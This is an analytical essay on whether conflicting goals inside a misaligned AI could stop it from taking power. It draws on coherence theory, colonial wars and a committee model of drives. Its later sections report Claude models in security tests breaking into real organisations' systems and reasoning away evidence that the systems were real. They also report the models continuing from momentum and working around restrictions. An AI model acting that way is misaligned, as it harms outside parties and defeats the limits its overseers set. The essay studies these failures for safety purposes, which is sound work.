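# Could Conflicting Goals Inside a Misaligned AI Restrain It?

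## What it means for an AI to be divided against itself

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much AI safety work concerns the possibility that a very capable misaligned AI would take power from people and keep it. Most proposals for preventing this try to give the AI better goals during training or to add controls that stop it from acting on bad ones. A misaligned AI might also fail to take or keep power because its own goals conflict.

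A government can be winning a war and still withdraw, as late colonial powers sometimes did, because its voters, ministers or soldiers no longer agree that the war is worth fighting. Division inside an AI might have the same effect. Restraint here means that an AI does not start, or gives up, a harmful project because of such division. If engineers shut the system down or a rival blocks it, that is not restraint, because outsiders prevented the harm. The general name for the division itself is incoherence, which means that a system does not pursue one consistent set of goals across its parts, contexts or runs.

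### Why the usual worry assumes a single goal

In a 2023 essay, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein set out the common argument that AI could lead to catastrophe in four steps. First, people build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans. Second, the machines keep improving until they far exceed any human or human institution. Third, they are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have. Fourth, if that goal differs even slightly from human values, the outcome is disastrous, because overthrowing governments would help a sufficiently powerful agent carry out many plans, including one to make as many paperclips as possible.

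The third step assumes that the AI is consistent as well as skilled. A machine might be brilliant at every separate task and still not direct that ability toward a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein calls the missing property supercoherence, meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or institution. His "hot mess" hypothesis holds that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) likewise points out that the standard scenario requires a system that has the wrong objective and also remains a coherent optimiser over a long horizon.

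The long horizon matters because taking power requires many stages, most of which are worthless on their own. The forum writer tsvibt (2022), in *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence*, gives the example of a construction crew that digs trenches, pours concrete and nails up studs, but has nothing anyone could live in until late in the work. Similarly, an AI that lost interest early on would not gain power, though what it had already done might well be dangerous.

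The strictest form of consistency that the worry about misaligned AI might require is strong coherence, which DragonGod's *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) argues against. A strongly coherent system has final goals that never change, and its decisions approximate choosing the available action with the highest expected score on a single fixed utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. DragonGod argues that no human or animal fits this description. Fear, play and friendship influence a person's decisions in some contexts and not in others, and nothing adds them up into one permanent score. Replies to the post conceded part of this but still defended the worry. One held that an agent made of such contextual influences can become quite goal-directed simply by having them stop interfering with one another, without ever maximising a single function. Another pointed out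 that an agent with changeable values might leave itself as it is and build a separate machine with a fixed goal.

Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, also gives a weaker version in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He says the single narrow goal is a hidden assumption that has not held up in practice, since models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. But he still sees a danger, because models develop many strange behaviours, of which some fraction will be coherent, focused and persistent, and some fraction will be destructive. He adds that more capable models stay coherent for longer, because longer tasks require it. On this view, a catastrophe needs only one destructive project that lasts long enough, however disordered the system's other motives are. This requires much less than strong coherence, and to restrain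 the AI, internal division would have to prevent even one such project.

### Model, instance and run

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then train them further to act as assistants and carry out tasks. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. The model is the network with those weights. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the model as an abstract function, which does not change during a conversation.

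An instance is one running copy of a model, and many instances can share the same weights. A run is one continuous episode of a model's work, from its first instruction to its end. When a copy does one job and then stops, its instance and its run coincide, but "instance" is used for counting the copies at work at one time and "run" for following one stretch of work.

An instance cannot be identified with a particular computer because, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, a provider may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, while a single chip handles several conversations in parallel. Philosophers therefore separate the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation wherever the computation happens. The virtual instance is the relevant one here. A conversation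 can also pass from one model to another, in which case some philosophers speak of a thread. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how users recognise an AI's character, also distinguishes the scaffold, the larger system that supports the conversation, and says that most chatbot users plausibly do not know enough about how companies deliver AI to make these distinctions.

It matters whether opposed tendencies occur within one run or in separate runs, because the parts of a single run are much more closely connected. At each token, a language model stores a record of what it has computed, and at later tokens it retrieves what is relevant. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a model at least twenty times smaller than the leading systems, each new prediction by the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions),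 and each link carries a signal of 128 numbers. Separate runs have no such links, only the same weights and whatever notes or messages the scaffold lets them exchange. Two opposed tendencies within a run can therefore interact, and one can check the other, while tendencies in separate runs may never interact at all.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented story to show how hard it can be to count AI agents. In 2030, a man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to his home because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The eighteen instances of the assistant could be counted as one agent, because they began identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.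 Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note that such a cluster may have identical goals, competing goals, or a mixture of the two. A search for division in an AI therefore has to look within a single run, across the different contexts in which one model works, and across the many instances running at the same time.

### Three kinds of incoherence

**Conflicting drives** are two or more tendencies active in the same run that favour different actions. Anthropic's researchers saw a case of this while training Claude Opus 4.6, which Parker (2026) recounts from the company's published report on the model. The model had computed the answer to a mathematics problem as 24, but training had left it with a memorised answer of 48, and it kept failing to write 24. The developers call this answer thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, says it occurs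 in an estimated 0.01% of transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Usually the model recovers and finishes. Occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer, which is roughly what abandoning a project through internal conflict would look like in a task this small.

Although a conflict over a number differs from a conflict over goals, there is some reason to think that an AI's motives are mixed in a similar way. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that much, perhaps most, of current systems' misbehaviour comes from "a kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than from one coherent aim.

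A model can also be divided between **context-dependent personas**, which are characters with typical values and manners that it takes on in some contexts and drops in others. By default a commercial model behaves as a helpful assistant, but Beckmann and Butlin note that users can prompt it in ways that change its behaviour radically. They also describe emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code can take on a broadly "evil" character that also appears in contexts unrelated to code. That character is itself fairly coherent. A model with several personas may thus be inconsistent across contexts but quite single-minded within each, and Amodei warns that testing might therefore miss a dangerous personality.

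**Random variation between runs** can occur without opposed tendencies or a change of context. A language model normally picks each token by chance from a range of likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected many times, with two possible answers, and the model switched between them on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variation was among the highest in their data. They measure this behaviour with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

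Conflicting drives are most like a divided government, because both sides are present when the AI makes a decision. A change of persona is more like a change of government, which may end a war or begin one. Random variation doesn't resemble a political faction, since the AI might drop a harmful plan in one run and take it up again in the next, without a reason either time.

### Relative and absolute coherence

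Hägele and colleagues' work set off a dispute on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that error-incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent by this measure, because its mistakes are consistent. One commenter argued that both sides were conflating two notions and proposed separate names for them.

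Relative coherence is how well a system's parts are coordinated compared with how well they could be after small rearrangements. One judges it by asking how poorly coordinated the parts are, how much more value the system could get by using the same parts differently, and whether it makes sense to see all the parts as serving one purpose. Absolute coherence is how much a system can bring together to work on a task.

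The commenter's example was Google, which is probably less coherent today than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is far more capable. Ten people in a room know what the others are doing, while teams in a very large company duplicate one another's work, and one division may spend months on something another is about to make useless. Sohl-Dickstein offers a rough rule that effective capability about equals total capability multiplied by the fraction the system applies coherently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a founding team of ten directs 90% of its effort to the common purpose, and a later company of 10,000 directs only 30%. The coordinated effort grows from nine people's work to 3,000 people's work. Relative coherence, the share of effort that is coordinated, has fallen by two thirds, but absolute coherence, the total amount of coordinated effort, has grown more than three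 hundredfold.

The same can happen in one mind. A student who learns some theorems superficially can solve more problems than before, though the new knowledge connects poorly with the old. Another participant in the discussion thought this a mild kind of incoherence, since the new knowledge does not obstruct anything, and contrasted it with a person who repeatedly makes a commitment, abandons it, and makes it again. The contrast matters for the comparison with governments. A state that gives up a war it is winning has plenty of absolute coherence, since it can raise, supply and direct an army overseas, but it lacks agreement about whether to go on. Waste alone would not have brought the army home, just as duplicated work alone does not drive a large company out of its market.

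The commenter and tsvibt disagree about whether low relative coherence can last. The commenter thinks it plausible that this kind of coherence does not typically increase with capability. tsvibt, who had drawn a similar distinction in 2022, leans the other way. In that distinction, "counting-down" coherence measures how far a mind falls short of a perfectly efficient agent, and "counting-up" coherence measures how far it rises above a rock. tsvibt argues that as a mind gains more working parts and methods, it makes fewer errors that an onlooker could point out, until enough counting-up coherence starts to look like counting-down coherence. If tsvibt is right, an AI's divisions are temporary, and any restraint they provide would weaken as the AI improved.

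### Two claims to test

One claim is that incoherence makes an AI less likely to take and keep control of a society. That is a long project, and a system that works against itself or changes its goals along the way has more chances to abandon it. Hägele and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experiments. They expect future AIs to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The claim holds only if the division concerns the harmful project itself, the part that opposes it can stop it, and other runs and copies don't start it again.

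The rival claim is that incoherence only makes an AI's behaviour less predictable. On this account, a divided system does harm on some occasions and refrains on others, nobody can predict which, and a capable enough system can still prevail despite a great deal of internal waste. If incoherence does restrain an AI, the more divided of two equally capable systems should abandon long, harmful projects more often, whereas if it only makes behaviour less predictable, both should complete such projects about equally often.

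## How division at home ended wars that were being won

In the decades after the Second World War, several states withdrew from wars against much weaker opponents, some of them while their armies were winning. The usual explanation is division at home. If this is right, these wars should show which kinds of division make a powerful agent give up a project and which do not.

### How a limited war wears down the stronger side

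The political scientist Mack (1975) gave the classic version of this explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000 men. After the Vietnamese began fighting in 1946, France failed to hold the country with almost 200,000. The Vietnamese could not invade France, and however many French soldiers they killed, France could in principle have sent more. Mack concluded that insurgents in such wars win by wearing down the other side's political ability to keep fighting.

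The process begins with unequal stakes. The war is total for people living under occupation but limited for the stronger state, because that state will survive a defeat. A state fighting for survival puts the war ahead of everything else, as Britain did against Nazi Germany, when its parties suspended elections and formed a coalition. In a limited war, the generals have to compete with ministries and interest groups for money, men and attention.

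This competition does little harm if the war ends quickly. Most colonial campaigns of the late nineteenth century ended quickly, and few people at home objected to them. Insurgents therefore need to avoid a decisive defeat and keep doing damage, above all political damage. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954 the Vietnamese defeated only about 3% of the French forces in Indochina, but the shock left the French government unable to send more troops. In the Tet offensive of 1968 the communist forces in Vietnam suffered what the American command could call a dramatic defeat. Yet Washington then refused its generals' request for reinforcements for the first time, when they asked for another 200,000 men.

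As the war drags on, taxes and prices rise, the state may bring in conscription, and the people who bear these burdens ask what they are for. Soldiers become less willing to risk their lives. Moral objections also carry more weight when the nation's survival isn't at stake. Mack points out that the firebombing of Dresden caused no moral outrage in Britain, whereas napalm and the bombing of civilian areas in Vietnam caused widespread protest. Eventually the quarrel takes up political time that leaders need for other things. Opponents of the war gain strength until the government has to withdraw, even if its leaders haven't changed their minds about whether the war was right.

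In this account, a state withdraws because a long and costly war has itself turned important groups against it, not because the state is generally disorganised. Mack expected this to happen in dictatorships too, although there the quarrel would mostly stay within the ruling elite. His example was Portugal, where some of the elite wanted to keep the African colonies and younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community, which would require ending the wars. In the spring of 1974, after he had finished the article, a coup brought down the regime, and the new government soon moved towards withdrawal.

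Mack observes that the war was deeply divisive in every case where the insurgents won, but this does not show how often divided states carry on and win. Britain won the Boer War of 1899–1902, one of his own examples, despite opposition at home.

### France in Algeria

The Algerian war of 1954–62 is the clearest case of the winning side withdrawing. *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (Merom 2003) describes how thoroughly the French had gained the upper hand. The rebels' National Liberation Front (FLN) grew stronger until 1957. In January of that year the French gave General Massu full powers in Algiers, and within nine months his forces had virtually destroyed the FLN's network in the city. By 1958 the army had built barriers of fences, electric wires and minefields along the borders with Morocco and Tunisia, which cut the rebels off from most of their supplies. From 1959 General Challe cleared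 the countryside one sector at a time.

At its peak in 1958, the FLN had about 20,000 regular fighters in Algeria and at least as many auxiliaries. By 1961 some 200,000 Algerian Muslims were fighting on the French side. In the summer of 1960 the head of the FLN's government in exile reported that the forces inside Algeria could not survive for long without fresh troops, weapons and money. In 1962 France recognised the FLN as the sole representative of the Algerians and gave the country independence with its territory intact.

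Hardly anyone in French politics had wanted this when the war began. Merom notes that the government could present the war as a matter of core national security because Algeria was legally part of France. The Socialist Guy Mollet came to power after his alliance campaigned for peace in Algeria in the January 1956 election, but his government gave the army full powers there and sent large numbers of conscripts. Even the Communist Party, which opposed colonial rule in principle, voted for the special powers.

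Merom attributes the reversal to the state's dependence on society and the opposition of a critical minority of citizens. The state needed resources from society, above all soldiers. Merom calls this need for soldiers "instrumental dependence", and it gave people outside the government influence over what the government could do. Some citizens, often from the educated middle class, rejected the sacrifices the war demanded or the army's brutality. Because France was a democracy, they could use the press, protest and party politics to put pressure on the government.

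An army can often reduce its own casualties by treating the enemy more brutally, so a public that will accept few casualties must accept a good deal of brutality if the army is to win. France lost between 25,000 and 30,000 soldiers in eight years in Algeria, a small number compared with its earlier wars. Merom reports that the French debate about whether the war was worth it centred on the economy and never really on deaths in battle. But the army had won in Algiers partly by torture, and when this became known, it helped turn French opinion against the war. Mack agrees that torture had this effect but thinks the war's burden on the French themselves mattered more than sympathy for the Algerians.

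The historian Irwin M. Wall doubts that France's decision to withdraw from Algeria was mainly domestic. He thinks the outcome depended primarily on France's relations with Washington, NATO and the United Nations. Merom considers the great powers much less important. The Americans disliked the war but did not want to upset an ally they needed in Europe, and the Soviet Union had little power to act in North Africa. If Wall is right, Algeria partly resembles Indonesia, where, according to Mack, the critical factor was an American threat to cut off the Netherlands' Marshall Plan aid. A withdrawal under outside pressure of that sort would not count as restraint.

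In *Great Powers, Small Wars* (2014), the historian Larisa Deriglazova used two databases of international conflicts to examine why great powers lose. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* reports that her figures support the theory that they lose because political will erodes at home, though the reviewer thought she had matched her case studies badly.

### Strategy as a rival explanation

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, raises three objections to Mack. First, a state's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about a war. Britain was vastly stronger than the two Boer republics, but it fought them as if its empire were at stake because it believed the sea route to India was under threat. Second, political opposition takes time to build, and Mack's theory doesn't explain why some unequal wars last long enough for this and others don't. Third, if a large gap in power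 always weakened the stronger side's resolve, strong states should lose about equally often in every period, but they have lost more and more often since 1800.

His own explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight. An indirect approach aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as when guerrillas wear an army down or a strong state attacks civilians. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side should win quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. If they use opposite approaches, the war should drag on and the weaker side should win.

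Arreguín-Toft tested this on wars fought between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments. Strong sides won 76% of the same-approach wars, while weak sides won 63% of the opposite-approach wars. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average and opposite-approach wars 4.86 years.

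The correlation is statistically significant, but the theory does worse on the wars that prompted the debate. The appendix lists only 22 opposite-approach wars. It classes Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach wars that the stronger side lost, so the most famous withdrawals are exceptions to the theory. The coding is also not entirely consistent, since a footnote lists the American intervention in Vietnam as an opposite-approach war.

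Strategy also explains little of the historical trend. The table takes the share of opposite-approach wars from Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article, whose last period ends in 1998, and the strong side's win rates from his later book of the same title.

| Period | Wars won by the strong side | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
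| 1950–99 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Between the first period and the last, the share of opposite-approach wars rose by about 16 percentage points. Strong sides won 76% of same-approach wars and 37% of opposite-approach wars, so the change in strategies should have lowered their overall win rate by about 6 points (16% of the 39-point difference). Their win rate actually fell by 39 points. This calculation is rough because the two lists of wars differ slightly, but it leaves most of the decline unexplained. Changes in domestic politics and the spread of nationalism among colonised peoples might each account for some of the rest.

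Arreguín-Toft keeps domestic opposition as the last step in the process. He thinks that American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, and that the United States withdrew because public opinion had turned against the war. He argues that such opposition takes effect only when victory takes longer than people expected, which is close to Mack's view. If they are right, division would do little to restrain a state that won quickly.

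### How division can keep a war going

Research on political institutions gives a reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that a government will leave a war once enough people turn against it. Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group that has to agree before the status quo can change, such as a president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition. Having more veto players makes policy harder to change, and Tsebelis's *Veto Players* adds that greater ideological distance between them does too. Once a war has begun, it is the status quo, and every veto player has to agree to withdraw. Divisions among them can therefore prolong a war, even though the same divisions would have made it hard to start.

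Spruyt (2005) reaches a similar conclusion about decolonisation in *Ending Empire*, which draws on the British, French, Dutch and Portuguese empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union. Spruyt argues that hard-liners in a fragmented political system have more opportunities to veto concessions to nationalists, which makes violent conflict more likely. If so, the most divided governments may be the least able to withdraw from the territories they rule.

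France changed its constitution in the middle of the Algerian war, which allows a comparison within one country. Under the Fourth Republic, governments depended on unstable coalitions in parliament. About a million settlers lived in Algeria, and Merom writes that in 1954 their lobby and the army were sure to veto anything they saw as abandonment. In 1958 army officers seized power in Algeria and threatened to overthrow the government in Paris. The Nation's *The Afterlives of Charles de Gaulle* recounts that Charles de Gaulle then became premier, ruled by decree, and founded the Fifth Republic with a much stronger presidency.

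The officers had expected de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. Instead he appealed directly to the voters through referendums and negotiated independence. Part of the army tried to overthrow him and failed. The Nation's *The Making of France's Presidential System* traces the French president's special authority over foreign and military affairs to the referendum that ended the war. Division had given France a reason to leave Algeria, but France left only after de Gaulle had gained enough power to overrule those who wanted to stay.

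The comparison is imperfect because time had also passed. The war had already lasted more than three years when de Gaulle took office, and he took about four more to end it. Merom also rejects the idea that the Fourth Republic was too deadlocked to act. The same unstable system ended the war in Indochina and began the withdrawal from Tunisia and Morocco, while the United States, with a stable system, fought on in Vietnam for years. Algeria seems to have differed more in the strength of one group that refused to agree, the settlers, than in the number of parties that had to agree. The settlers stood to lose their whole position, and they had much of the army on their side.

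A strong executive does not ensure withdrawal either. Portugal's dictatorship could silence popular opposition, and it held on to its colonies long after more powerful empires had given up theirs. Concentrated power helps end a war only if the people in power want to end the war, or if others who want to end it can take power from them.

### Conquerors who fought each other and stayed

The Spaniards in sixteenth-century Peru were more violently divided than the French were over Algeria. Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro had been partners in the conquest of the Inca empire, but they fell out over who should control Cuzco. Pizarro's side defeated Almagro in 1538 and executed him. Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in Lima three years later, and a royal governor defeated them in 1542.

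Another war followed when the Spanish Crown issued the New Laws of 1542, which limited the colonists' rights to the labour and tribute of indigenous people. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a revolt, and in 1546 his army killed the viceroy, the king's representative in Peru. A new royal envoy defeated and executed Gonzalo in 1548.

Throughout these years an independent Inca state survived in the mountains at Vilcabamba. The Spaniards' wars with each other gave it some relief but never made them leave, and they conquered it in 1572. Their factions were fighting over who should rule Peru and enjoy its wealth. None wanted to give the country back, so whoever won continued the conquest. Even the Crown, which sought to curb the colonists' abuses, wanted an empire it could control better. When the colonists resisted, it revoked the part of the New Laws that would have stopped them from leaving their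 grants of labour and tribute to their heirs.

The men who fought in Peru also expected to share in the spoils, so their losses in the civil wars gave them a reason to defeat their rivals rather than go home. In Algeria, French taxpayers funded the war and conscripts fought it, but most of them gained little from it.

### Four conditions for restraint through division

These cases suggest that division leads to restraint only when four conditions all hold. In an AI, the divided parts could be drives within a run, personas or separate instances.

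1. **Some part registers the cost.** According to Mack, American bombing created more refugees in Laos than in Vietnam but caused much less controversy, because the authorities kept the press out of the battle zones. Colonial powers also hid the cost of their wars from voters, as Merom describes, by relying on foreign, indigenous and professional troops. In an AI, some part would have to represent the harm or expense of the project while there was still time to stop. A project that succeeded quickly and cheaply might never give it much to register.

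2. **That part prefers to stop.** People who see the cost of a war may decide to fight harder. Before he took office, Mollet had called the Algerian war stupid. In February 1956 angry settlers in Algiers pelted him with tomatoes, and he came round to the view that France would be nothing without Algeria. In Peru every faction knew what the civil wars cost and still wanted the colony. An AI whose drives disagreed only about how to take power, or what to use it for, would be divided in the same harmless way, from its own point of view, and just as dangerous to everyone else.

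3. **It has the power to stop the project.** British opponents of the Boer War did not have that power, and neither did the French protesters who tried to resist the call-ups of 1955 and 1956. How much power a part needs depends on what happens if nobody agrees. To limit the war in Vietnam after the Tet offensive, Washington only had to refuse the extra troops. To leave Algeria, de Gaulle had to make a decision and enforce it against officers who were ready to mutiny. A drive that can withhold something the project needs at every step is therefore in a stronger position than one that has to get the whole system to reverse course.

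4. **The other parts cannot simply start again.** Settlers in Algeria tried to keep the territory by force when they saw that de Gaulle was going to give it up, and the French army's last task there was to hunt down their terrorist organisation, the OAS. In Rhodesia the white settlers declared independence from Britain in 1965 and continued minority rule on their own. Mack thought that such settlers could be a more formidable enemy than the distant state had been, because they were fighting for their own survival and felt almost no constraint on the use of force. Similarly, if one run of an AI abandons a harmful plan and another run or copy can take it up, the first has only delayed it.

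## Conflicting drives as a committee

A drive that opposes a harmful project restrains an AI only if that drive can stop the project. In a government, laws and party agreements determine whose consent a decision needs. Nobody sets such rules for the drives inside a language model, so it helps to work out what different rules would lead to before looking at how real models behave.

### When every member has a veto

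John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts from coherence theorems, which show, roughly, that an agent either behaves as if it maximised a single utility function or throws away resources. Wentworth is interested in agents that do neither because their preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked.

His example is an agent with a pizza. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and it likes the two toppings together best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would trade back and forth as long as trading was free. Its preferences are also acyclic, so it would never pay for a series of trades that left it where it began, as an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could.

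A committee of two would behave the same way. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, neither cares about the other's topping, and the pizza changes only if neither objects. They will add a missing topping, but they will never agree to swap one for the other. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts only changes that make no member worse off.

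The committee keeps what it has, so its behaviour depends on its history. Two identical committees will keep eating different pizzas if one was handed pepperoni and the other mushroom. Wentworth thinks much real behaviour depends on history in this way, and he would bet that a human mind is closer to several negotiating agents than to a single maximiser.

The result shows that a committee could produce the agent's choices, but it does not show that the agent contains separate parts. Wentworth also leaves out uncertainty, which any AI with a long project would face. One commenter on the essay doubted that real minds need unanimity, since groups of subagents might compete for control. Another replied that only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision count, and that these do look like a unanimous committee. They resemble veto players in a government, whose disagreements keep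 existing policy in place.

### One campaign under different rules

Suppose an AI could begin a long campaign to take control of something that people want to keep. There are three possible states: no campaign (H), a running campaign (C) and an abandoned campaign (W). Once the AI begins a campaign, it cannot return to H, because even an abandoned campaign leaves damage and suspicion.

The AI has two drives. Drive X is a desire for what the campaign would bring, and it values H, C and W at 1, 3 and 0. Drive Y is an aversion to the harm, and it values them at 3, 0 and 2. Both drives rank never starting (H) above starting and then giving up (W), but X ranks a running campaign (C) first and Y ranks it last.

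Under a **mutual veto**, either drive can block a change, so the AI stays out of a campaign if it starts at H and stays in one if it starts at C. At H, X favors starting the campaign, but Y vetoes it. At C, Y favors stopping, which X vetoes because it would take X from 3 to 0.

**Taking turns.** The system starts the campaign when X is in control and abandons it when Y takes over. When X regains control, it restarts the campaign because it prefers C to W. The cycle repeats and does harm each time.

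With **an equally weighted sum** of the two drives' values, H scores 4, C scores 3 and W scores 2. A system at H stays there. If the campaign is already running, the system continues it because 3 is more than 2, and it would restart an abandoned campaign for the same reason.

When X counts double in the sum, the totals are 5, 6 and 2, so the system starts the campaign and continues it.

Y could also have more weight, or each new step of the campaign could require the consent of both drives, so that the campaign stops when they disagree. The table includes both cases.

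| Rule | No campaign yet | Campaign running | Campaign abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to any change | Never starts | Never stops | Never restarts |
| The drives take turns | X starts it | Y stops it | X restarts it |
| Equal weights (4, 3, 2) | Never starts | Continues | Restarts |
| X counts double (5, 6, 2) | Starts | Continues | Restarts |
| Y counts double (7, 3, 4) | Never starts | Stops | Never restarts |
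| Both must agree to each step | Never starts | Stops | Never restarts |

X and Y disagree in the same way in every row, so the result depends much more on the rule for combining the drives than on the fact that they conflict. With a weighted sum, it also depends heavily on the weights. If X counts *w* times as much as Y, the totals are *w* + 3 for H, 3*w* for C and 2 for W. The system starts a campaign only when *w* is above 1.5 and gives up a running one only when *w* is below two thirds. Between those values, it would not start a campaign but would finish one already under way.

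The first and last rows differ only in whether a running campaign continues or stops when the drives can't agree. If an AI agent tends to keep doing what it has been doing, the campaign continues by default and the first row is the better model. This holds even though the agent has to produce each new action, which might seem to give Y a chance to refuse every time.

A system can find itself in C without ever having chosen to go there. A user may have started the project, or a harmless task may have become harmful halfway through. (The example also assumes that the drives don't bargain with each other, although some theorists expect that they would.)

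### Claude models that carried on

Something like this happened during security tests of four Claude models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, which involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

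Anthropic identified two faults in the models. They were reckless, willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of the task, and their reasoning was biased, because they read the evidence selectively and so justified carrying on.

The worst case was Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate instances of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the instances judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said that the evidence was real at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also paused the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers conceded that they might. By action 250 of 1,881, this had fallen to about 15%.

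Mythos 5 may have had no internal conflict and just mistakenly believed the exercise was a simulation, as it had been told. To test this, Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and planted evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model remarked that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond its limits stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it noted that the systems were probably real, or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

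Only an outright statement that the system was live on the public internet changed this. The model then never carried out its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it did have some reluctance to harm outsiders, which prevailed once the facts were clear. Until then, the drive to finish the task seems to have influenced how the model interpreted the facts. A reluctance to cause harm can't restrain a model if another drive leads it to explain the harm away.

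Anthropic's researchers also suspected that the model continued mainly because it was already doing so. They replayed the run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were within bounds. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once 90% of the time. When the model had done one turn of its own work since the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and this fell to 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The effect is similar to the first row of the table, in which a running project is the default.

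One of the four models, an unreleased research model, did restrain itself. It had tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and broken into a neighbouring system. Then it recognised the name of a real company, declared it off limits and stopped. But when researchers replayed the next ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts.

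The 5.5% chance of stopping is more reassuring if a model's decisions about whether to stop are independent of one another. If each stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about two thirds of runs would stop within 200 actions. But if the decisions are closely correlated, a run that continues past one such point may continue past them all. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

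Offering the research model a way out made far more difference. Researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they replayed the task from the moment its proper target went offline, the model gave up within four turns every time. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started while it was debating whether the internet was real.

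By contrast, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to finish and broke into an outsider's system. It tried to quit because the task had become impossible, not because it had noticed any harm, so this wasn't an objection of Drive Y's kind. Still, the model had a tendency to stop and no way to act on it.

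Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference in replays, where the model acted against the company about two thirds of the time either way. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without altering anything. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model objected to acting without authority but rarely checked whether it had that authority.

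These cases are few, and all come from exercises in which the models were ordered to attack something. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The other 34 runs can't all count as restraint, because a run in which the model never considered overstepping involved no conflict.

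AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

In ordinary work the stakes are lower, but the drive to finish a task can still outweigh other drives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

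Developers can shift the balance between such drives. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle prevented success. It released another version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. In a later comparison that rated biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where lower is better, a version with more of this training scored about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

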